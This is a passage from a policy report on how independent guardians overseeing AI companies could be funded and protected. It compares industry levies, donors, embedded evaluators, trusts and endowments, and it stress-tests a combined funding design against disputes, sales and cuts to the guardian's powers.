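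## Money from outside the company

Contracts, trusts and gifts of shares begin with the company's own money. A guardian might be freer if its money came from the whole industry, taxpayers or donors, or if a court made the losing side pay the guardian's legal bills. These sources are harder to arrange, so it matters whether an overseer's reports depend on who pays it.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

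The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system for two years. They took 473 plants in two cities, picked 233 at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

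- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their chimneys, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report that a plant met the limit when it didn't. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules became more honest only at the plants where the new rules applied. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ from one another), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

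Nobody can tell how much of this came from the payment alone, because the same plants got all the changes together. Auditors may have become honest because they no longer needed the plant to rehire them, because they were paid enough to do the job properly, or because they feared the engineers would catch them. With a central pool but no repeat measurements, auditors might have kept inventing their readings.

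A guardian's work is also harder to check than an auditor's. An engineer can measure a chimney again, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a company tested its model thoroughly enough. The plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could shut them down.

Even so, the experiment is a strong argument against letting a company choose, pay and rehire its own overseer. It also supports checking the overseer's work, no matter who pays for it. The model guardian spends about $450,000 a year on benchmark tests, so an outside laboratory could repeat a random fifth of them for about $90,000.

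### A levy on the whole industry

The US audit system has had a central pool of this kind for more than twenty years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules those companies follow.

Earlier arrangements had relied on the industry's goodwill. The accounting profession's trade body funded the PCAOB's predecessor. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked the predecessor in 2000 to check whether the largest firms were obeying the rules against owning shares in companies they audited, the trade body refused to pay for the checks. FASB depended on sales of its publications and on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies. In 2001, the year it collapsed, the energy company Enron considered giving $500,000 to FASB's international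 counterpart. An email from Enron's lead auditor shows that the company wanted to know whether such gifts would bring access to the rule-making process.

Congress replaced both arrangements with a compulsory fee in section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which govinfo publishes in its official form. For the PCAOB, whose page *Accounting Support Fee* explains the main steps, it works like this:

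1. The PCAOB proposes a yearly budget, which the SEC has to approve.
2. The PCAOB subtracts the registration and annual fees it collects from audit firms. Listed companies and broker-dealers owe the rest.
3. Each listed company's share depends on its market value, and the smallest companies pay nothing.
4. An auditor may not sign off the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue.

Listed companies owe the PCAOB $280.3 million for 2026, so a company with 1 percent of their combined value pays about $2.8 million. No single company can defund the PCAOB by refusing to pay, and the audit firms it inspects supply very little of its money.

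The SEC can still cut the budget. It approved $399.7 million for the PCAOB for 2025. That October the PCAOB, under pressure from a new SEC chairman, proposed a 2026 budget that cut its board members' salaries by 20 percent. In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent, CFO Brew (2026) reported. Thomson Reuters reported that the PCAOB expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817 by the end of the year.

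*Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, by the SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), called the budget "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission". The SEC was therefore using the budget to change what the PCAOB does as well as to save money. The cut was fairly mild. The PCAOB's chair would earn about $323,000, according to Thomson Reuters, and more than nine-tenths of the staff would keep their jobs. But the fee fell faster than the budget, from about $376 million to $306 million. The PCAOB has to cover the remaining $56 million of its budget from other sources, presumably mostly savings that it could have used to soften a later cut.

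FASB has somewhat better protection. Under the law, as published in Justia's *2021 US Code*, FASB's fee should provide "an independent, stable source of funding", subject to the SEC's review. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC reviewed FASB's budget in March and found the fee fair and reasonable. That may reflect the SEC's priorities more than the law, since its chairman wanted to rein in the PCAOB. Congress can also undo either arrangement. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that part.

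A similar levy could pay for guardians at AI companies. If five developers each had a guardian like the model guardian, the guardians' routine budgets would total $40 million a year. A developer with 40 percent of the group's revenue would owe $16 million of that, and if it refused to pay, all five guardians would share the loss. A shared pool would also need less money for disputes than five separate reserves. With one two-year dispute every ten years, each guardian would be in dispute about a fifth of the time. If disputes at the five companies were independent, four or more would coincide less than 1 percent of the time. The pool could then hold three reserves of $30 million instead of five, saving $60 million, as long as the levy refilled it after each dispute. This calculation would fail in an industry-wide crisis, because the disputes would no longer be independent.

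A levy can pay for confidential work. Inspectors at the levy-funded PCAOB read audit firms' private files, and much of what they find is confidential by law. The main obstacle is political, because only a legislature can make companies pay, and developers would object to financing a body that a rival had designed for itself. Legislators would probably want to set standards for guardians first, or to pay a public inspector instead.

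### Attorneys general

State attorneys general can enforce some companies' public commitments without taking money from those companies. They can demand documents and go to court. OpenAI made its restructuring concessions to two state attorneys general.

Their offices are small for the job. The Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities in the US states in 2016, an average of about seven per state, when the country had more than a million nonprofits. Few of them could have understood the logs of a safety test, and state salaries won't attract many people who can.

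This makes some promises much easier to enforce than others. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of OpenAI's deal by critics a year later, found that Paul Christiano's appointment had given the Foundation its required second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. It graded the result as meeting the minimum requirements but not the intent. Anyone can count directors, but deciding whether the Foundation's safety committee had enough evidence to approve a model would take months of expert work.

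Legislators set an attorney general's budget, usually every year, and a company has no direct way to cut it. But an attorney general can lose interest in a company much faster than the budget changes. A newly elected one may have different priorities, and even a sympathetic one may move the lawyers to a more urgent case at any time. An attorney general's legal authority is strongest over charities such as the OpenAI Foundation, and probably weaker over a for-profit company whose guardian is a purpose trust.

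A guardian also can't expect an attorney general to pay its staff. At best, the state brings a case that the guardian would otherwise have to bring. That could save the model guardian the $13.6 million it sets aside for a full trial, but the guardian would still need analysts to find the problem and lawyers to work out whether it may share confidential evidence with the state.

### Donors

Donations already pay for some important outside checks on AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, gets nearly all its money this way. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses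 donations from employees of frontier developers.

That rule doesn't remove every tie to the industry. METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences and used to run Google, invested in the same round. Neither investment is evidence that anyone has influenced METR's work. But wealthy donors who worry about AI have often made their money in technology or invested in it, so a guardian that refused them all might find few others. It could at least publish its donors' holdings in the company it oversees.

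Donors can also withdraw at the same time or lose their money. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund could no longer honor many of the grants it had promised. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, decided to return $1.25 million it had already received because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. A foundation may also appoint a new president who prefers to fund other causes, such as malaria prevention. Grants often last one to three years, and the foundation can choose not to renew them.

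Spreading the funding across more donors greatly reduces the damage if one leaves. If two donors each gave the model guardian $4 million a year and one left, it would lose half its budget. If five donors each gave $1.6 million and one left, the remaining $6.4 million would just cover the stripped-down budget of $6.2 million. The guardian could ask each donor to promise two years' notice, but a donor in financial trouble might be unable to keep that promise.

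Raising money from donors is harder when the work is confidential. A research group can send them its papers, but a guardian may have spent the year persuading a company to fix a flaw that the guardian can't disclose. Donors might also ask why they should pay to oversee a company worth almost a trillion dollars. They may be more willing to fund a start-up's guardian for a few years, or a legal fund that helps several guardians, than to pay the routine costs of overseeing one company indefinitely.

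### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 both companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises or with deep access to their systems. These evaluators do some of the work a guardian needs done, but they aren't guardians because they can't remove directors or stop a release. The terms they work under also help to separate the effects of payment from those of access.

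Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, to which Anthropic has given employee-like access, fits this description fairly well. The consulting firm Accenture is a harder case. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

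Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3 percent of it. Accenture could survive losing the work, but the managers responsible for the Anthropic account might still be reluctant to upset a partner whose products the firm uses widely.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

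| Evaluator | Works inside | Who pays | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic and OpenAI | Donors, though companies supply free use of their models | At Anthropic, METR publishes its conclusions, and the company can redact non-public information. |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | No common standard yet says what it must report. |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Not OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and workspace | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models. |
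| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Not established | It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information. |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not established | It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. |

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. Even so, companies have limited what it can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also decided which non-public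 facts METR could reveal.

The company controls the information an evaluator needs, so it can demand redactions as a condition of access whether or not it also pays a fee. Refusing payment therefore doesn't give the evaluator publication rights, but it does remove the threat that the company will stop the fee after an unwelcome report.

The terms of the OpenAI pilots vary a good deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site, starting in December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions. However, Apollo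 can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. This work may be very useful, but a guardian shouldn't count it as independent oversight until the guardian knows who is paying for it.

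Critics object more to the limits on access than to the money. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues more broadly against relying on METR, which has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges also points out that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. A month later, Anthropic announced METR's new access, with limits on Anthropic's own power over METR's reports. That answers part of the objection, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

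Guardians can benefit from this work without paying for it. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so the committee will see evidence the public can't. Six Apollo employees working for four months provide two person-years of work. At the model guardian's average staff cost, that would cost $600,000, close to the $675,000 the guardian budgets for outside researchers.

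But the evaluators and OpenAI agreed on the questions, and the committee may need answers to different ones. If the committee became worried about a particular release in March, Transluce's six weeks would be over. A guardian needs enough money to order its own tests, even if donors have already paid for several good ones.

### Recovering costs from the losing side

Under the American rule, each side in a lawsuit pays its own lawyers, so a guardian usually can't recover its legal fees even if it wins. Besides the exceptions for some stockholder suits, courts can make the loser pay if a statute or contract provides for it or if the loser has litigated in bad faith. In England, the loser usually pays most of the winner's costs.

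The American rule also protects a losing guardian from having to pay the company's legal costs. If the company spent $60 million defending itself, an English court could order the guardian to pay enough of that to use up its $30 million reserve, and the members might settle a good case to avoid the risk. A contract can let the guardian recover its costs without this risk by requiring the company to pay the guardian's reasonable costs if the guardian wins, but not requiring the guardian to pay the company's if it loses.

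Recovered legal costs would arrive too late to replace a reserve. Without a reserve, the model guardian would use up a year's routine budget in about four months of a dispute. The trial decision might come after two years, and the decision on costs months later, followed by an appeal. The company can't cancel a court's award, but a higher court can reduce it, as the Delaware Supreme Court did by more than four-fifths in the Tesla case.

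Many disputes also end in a settlement, so no court decides who lost. If the model guardian had a 40 percent chance of winning at trial and would recover 70 percent of its $30 million if it won, it would get back $8.4 million on average. That would help refill the reserve for the next dispute.

Investment firms that pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds are unlikely to solve the problem of timing, because an order to repeat a safety test produces no proceeds. A firm would also want to examine the evidence before investing, and the guardian would probably have promised the company not to show unpublished test results to outsiders.

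## Combining sources and testing the result

Outside money usually arrives too late or too unpredictably to fund a guardian through a dispute, so most of the budget still has to come from the company. The guardian can reduce the risk of this dependence by taking the company's money in several forms, because events that stop one form of payment may not stop another.

### A combined design for the model guardian

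Under the combined design, a contract obliges the company to pay the $8 million routine budget each January for the following year, so the guardian always holds at least a year's budget. An irrevocable trust holds another $30 million, which the guardian can spend only on a serious dispute. The trust replaces the letter of credit in the model clause, so the reserve doesn't depend on a bank's willingness to renew. The guardian chooses the trustees, who hold none of the company's shares and keep the money in short-term government bonds and in cash at several banks.

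The combined design requires $38 million of capital. A full endowment with the same reserve requires $230 million at a spending rate of 4 percent, so the combined design leaves the company with another $192 million to use in its business.

The company doesn't save all of that, because it still owes $8 million every year. If it could earn a real return of 4 percent elsewhere, the combined design, including the present value of those future payments, would cost $238 million, slightly more than the endowment. If it could earn 10 percent, the total would be $118 million. The combined design therefore suits a company that is growing fast or short of cash, but it leaves the guardian's salaries dependent on the company.

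### Five events

The table compares the combined design with five simpler ones. It assumes that every fund is full at the start and that no donor helps. The other assumptions are:

- **Dispute:** The guardian spends $23 million a year, evenly through the year. The trusts earn just enough to keep up with inflation, and the endowments earn 4 percent more than that.
- **Sale:** The buyer takes the models and the staff but none of the company's obligations to the guardian.
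- **Overspending:** The guardian spends $10 million in an ordinary year instead of $8 million.
- **Loss of powers:** The company goes on paying for routine work, and the guardian needs another $15 million a year to challenge the change.

| Design and capital | Company stops paying as a two-year dispute begins | Company is sold | Share price halves | Guardian overspends | Powers cut, money intact |
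|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement in arrears, no capital | No runway | No more money | A weaker company still owes the money | Company can refuse the extra $2 million | Company can refuse to pay for a challenge |
| One year paid ahead, $8 million | 4 months | 1 year of routine work | A weaker company still owes the money | Advance gone in 4 years | Pays for 6 months of a challenge |
| Fixed-term trust, $40 million | 21 months | 5 years of routine work | No loss | Lasts 4 years instead of 5 | Pays for 21 months |
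| Diversified endowment, $230 million | Outlasts the dispute with about $200 million left | Lasts indefinitely | Loses between $1 million and $40 million | Lasts about 41 years | Pays for the full two years |
| Endowment in company shares, $230 million | Outlasts the dispute if the share price holds | Shares become a claim on the sale proceeds | $3.4 million a year left for routine work | Lasts about 41 years if the share price holds | Pays for the full two years if the share price holds |
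| Combined design, $38 million | 20 months | 1 year of routine work, and $30 million to contest the sale | No loss on the reserve, but a weaker company owes the rest | Advance gone in 4 years, reserve untouched | Pays for the full two years |

The runways in the first column come from dividing the money by the rate of spending:

- One year paid ahead: $8 million ÷ $23 million × 12 = 4.2 months
- Fixed-term trust: $40 million ÷ $23 million × 12 = 20.9 months
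- Combined design: $38 million ÷ $23 million × 12 = 19.8 months
- Endowment after one year: $230 million × 1.04 − $23 million = $216.2 million
- Endowment after two years: $216.2 million × 1.04 − $23 million = $201.8 million

After the dispute, the endowment can still fund routine work indefinitely, but it has no reserve for the next dispute. A market fall early in the dispute would leave the endowment much weaker.

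In the worst case, the company skips a January payment just as the dispute begins, and the combined design's money runs out after 20 months, four months before the dispute ends. If the company paid in January and stopped the next day, the guardian would hold $46 million, enough for exactly two years. Dropping all independent testing and all searches for directors and members would extend the 20 months only to about 21 and a half. An $8 million bank letter of credit, which the guardian could draw on whenever a January payment failed to arrive, would close the gap and cost $80,000 a year at an assumed fee of 1 percent.

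A real dispute can outlast 20 months of funding. In July 2026 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation announced that it would suspend operations on December 31 unless it won a favorable ruling. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) dates the decision to cut the Foundation's funding to April 2025, 20 months before the planned suspension, and reports that the Foundation expected its case to continue into 2027. Magnum disputed this account and said it was "firmly committed" to funding the Foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026).

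*Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026) reports that the parent company also evicted the Foundation's three employees from their office that week. A guardian that works in the company's building and on the company's computers can lose both at short notice, however much money it has in trust. The model guardian should rent its own office and own its computers.

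If the company is sold, the combined design gives the guardian a year to find new money or enforce the contract against the buyer. The guardian would do better to act before the sale closes, while a court can still order the company to stop. It could pay for that attempt with the $2.8 million set aside for an injunction in the contest reserve.

The effect of a fall in the company's share price on a diversified endowment depends on why the price fell. If only the company is in trouble, its shares make up 1 percent of the $200 million endowment, and their price halves, the endowment loses $1 million. But a broad stock fund also owns shares in other AI companies and their suppliers. If all of these fell together and the fund lost a fifth of its value, the endowment would lose $40 million. The trustees can limit this loss by keeping a smaller share of the endowment in technology stocks than a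 broad market fund would.

The endowment performs worst when the guardian overspends. The guardian could exceed its budget by a quarter every year for four decades before the money ran out. Reimbursement exposes the problem at the first invoice, but only by letting the company judge the guardian's spending. Under the combined design, the yearly accounts would show the advance shrinking by $2 million, and the reserve's trustees would refuse to pay bills unrelated to a dispute.

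### Testing money and tenure together

The last column of the table assumes that the guardian is still allowed to bring a challenge. A full reserve is of no use if the company can remove the guardian's members or if they have no standing.

A company can weaken a guardian's powers without changing the guardian's budget. It could shorten the notice before a release from three weeks to three days, or narrow the definition of a major release. If the guardian elects four of seven directors, the company could enlarge the board to eleven and leave the guardian with a minority. The guardian's finances might even look healthier afterwards. If the model guardian lost its right to see safety tests, it would save the $1.5 million a year it spends on testing and have a longer runway.

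An irrevocable trust doesn't prevent such changes. Meta could not take back the money it had put into the Oversight Board's trust, but the trustees, with Meta's consent, replaced the trust's entire purpose clause in a deed the Board published. Nothing suggests that they meant to weaken the Board. But the parties had amended the agreement four times by August 2023, and they restated it in June 2025 and amended it again that December.

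The guardian's usable runway is therefore the shorter of how long its money lasts and how long its members can stay in office against the company's wishes. The Oversight Board agreement is one of the few that allow a calculation. Meta can tell trustees to resign near the start and end of each renewed term, which leaves them secure for an uninterrupted 24 or 18 months, depending on how the unclear text is read. Even 24 months would cover a two-year dispute only if it began on the first day of the secure period.

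The same agreement also lets Meta remove a trustee if anyone has filed a formal complaint with law enforcement in any country accusing the trustee of gross negligence or certain other misconduct. The clause doesn't require a charge or conviction. A company might never abuse such a clause, but a guardian's founders should allow removal only after a court or neutral reviewer has found that the misconduct happened.

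Anthropic's Trust shows why a tester has to read every document. In October 2026, before the stock offering, loops found that nobody could convert the Trust's special share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent. But the Trust's agreement allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to amend it without the trustees, as its designers had explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Someone who read only the certificate of incorporation might have missed this and thought the Trust secure.

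Suppose the model guardian has a 90 percent chance of getting through a dispute without running out of money, and a 50 percent chance of keeping its seats and powers. If the two are independent, it has a 45 percent chance of both. Spending another $192 million on a full endowment might raise the first chance to 99 percent and the combined chance to about 50 percent. A contract term that instead raised the chance of keeping its seats and powers to 80 percent would raise the combined chance to 72 percent and cost almost nothing.

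The two chances probably aren't independent, because a company that attacks a guardian's money also has reason to attack its seats. Magnum refused to pay the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and changed the rules for the brand's directors within the same few days. By August 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (Mishra, 2026) was describing the plaintiffs as former directors.

The combined design needs three more terms in its documents to survive the fifth event. Any cut in the guardian's powers should take effect only after two years, like a cut in its funding under the model clause. The trust agreement should define a challenge to such a cut as a serious dispute, so that the reserve can pay for it. The members who held office before the cut should control the reserve until a court has ruled. Investors could still vote openly to end the guardian, but nobody could end it quietly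 between one release and the next.

### Warning signs

Outsiders can't read most of a guardian's contracts, but they can look for signs of trouble once a year. The alarm levels below are suggestions for the model guardian.

| Sign | Alarm level | Where outsiders can see it today |
|---|---|---|
| Published accounts | None within nine months of the year's end | Yearly tax returns of the OpenAI Foundation and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation |
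| Runway at dispute spending | Less than 18 months | Nowhere precisely. The Oversight Board has announced routine funding through 2028, and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation has announced a closing date. |
| Disputed invoices or payments | More than $400,000 in total, or any older than 90 days | Ben & Jerry's, through the court case |
| Own counsel | No outside lawyer paid in the past year, or a firm that also works for the company | Ben & Jerry's, through the court case |
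| Requests refused on cost | Any refusal that no neutral person has reviewed | Nowhere |
| Empty seats | Any seat vacant for more than six months | All four companies |
| Office and computers | The company can withdraw them | Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which has already lost its office |

Several of these signs became visible at Ben & Jerry's only because the parties went to court. An outsider who checked in 2019 would have seen a charity with regular income and no obvious problem, so a lack of visible problems is weak evidence that a guardian's funding is secure.

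Anthropic's Trust reveals the least about its money. According to loops, the Trust has no duty to make public filings about itself. Anthropic (2026) has begun to publish a yearly report on its public benefit, which ends with a two-page commentary from the Trust, but the report's table of contents lists no accounts for the Trust. Without helping a competitor, Anthropic could add a single page giving the Trust's spending, how many months its money would last, the name of its law firm and the number of requests refused because of cost.

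The OpenAI Foundation's wealth would cover the model guardian's budget for thousands of years, so its runway doesn't need calculating. It is more useful to know how much of the foundation's spending goes to overseeing the company, which can't be worked out from its total spending on staff or grants.

The Oversight Board's agreement gives the trustees a strong right to advice. Each may hire lawyers at the trust's expense and decide what to pay them. Whether any trustee has hired a lawyer to oppose Meta isn't public. The trust's bank must also send Meta financial statements by the third day of every month, and audited ones every year. Once Meta has accepted them, the bank may publish them but isn't required to.

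In an arrangement like Meta's, the company already knows the guardian's runway, so keeping it secret only prevents everyone else from noticing that the money is running low. If the company doesn't know, publishing an exact figure would show it how long to wait for the money to run out. The guardian could instead publish a range, such as "more than 18 months".

### Who should run the test

The company shouldn't run the test, because it may benefit from a weak guardian. The guardian also has an interest in the result, since a poor one might bring it more money. The named outside nonprofit that can enforce the model clause is a better choice to appoint a reviewer. The trust should pay the reviewer, who should serve one fixed term so that neither side can reward a friendly report with reappointment. The Gujarat audits support both rules.

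The review needs an accountant to check the runway and a lawyer to check the powers. Assuming 100 hours of the lawyer's time and $30,000 for the accountant, it would cost the model guardian $100,000 a year, a little over 1 percent of its routine budget. The reviewer should finish by November, before the January payment is due.

Confidential contracts needn't prevent this. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested letting an auditor read the Trust's then-secret agreement and publish an impression of it. A reviewer could go further and publish, for each of the five events, whether the guardian survives, fails, or can't be judged from the documents. The last finding may be the most useful, because the two sides can easily clarify an unclear term while they are on good terms.

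The guardian should also rehearse a dispute, because reading the documents won't reveal every problem. It can ask the trust to pay a $10,000 legal bill from the reserve and time how long the money takes to arrive. It might find that the bank still has the signature of a member who left two years ago, or that the guardian's law firm has taken on the company as a client. Without the rehearsal, the guardian would discover such problems in the first week of a real dispute.

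Even a good rehearsal lacks the pressure of a real decision. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the real test of Anthropic's commitments will come if the public benefit becomes costly. The reviewer can establish whether a guardian could afford to oppose its company, but not whether its members would do so.

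### When new money is due

The contract should tie new funding to facts that an outsider can check. If it says the company will provide more "when appropriate", the two sides will argue about what that means during the next dispute.

The first trigger depends on the cost of a dispute. Each year the reviewer would estimate the cost of two years of litigation and investigation at current rates. If the reserve covered less than 90 percent of that estimate, the company would pay the difference within 90 days. If consumer prices rose by 3 percent a year and the cost of lawyers and experts by 5 percent, a reserve that only kept up with consumer prices would be about $6 million short, in today's money, after ten years. Small regular payments would avoid a large payment at the end of the decade.

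The company should also refill the guardian's reserve within 60 days of a settlement or final judgment. Otherwise, after spending its reserve on one dispute, the model guardian might have only its $8 million advance to pay for a second. The company could reasonably worry that the guardian would start disputes freely if every one led to a refill. The contract can therefore limit refills to one every five years, unless a court has found that the company broke its promises. The guardian would have to repay any money that the reviewer found it had spent outside its purpose.

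Some events should trigger an early test instead of a payment. If the company announces a sale, loses half its market value or proposes a change to the guardian's powers, the reviewer would repeat the relevant part of the test within 30 days. For a sale, the reviewer would check whether the buyer has signed the funding contract. For a change in powers, the reviewer would publish lists of the guardian's powers before and after the change, and the company could not put the change to a vote until stockholders had seen both.
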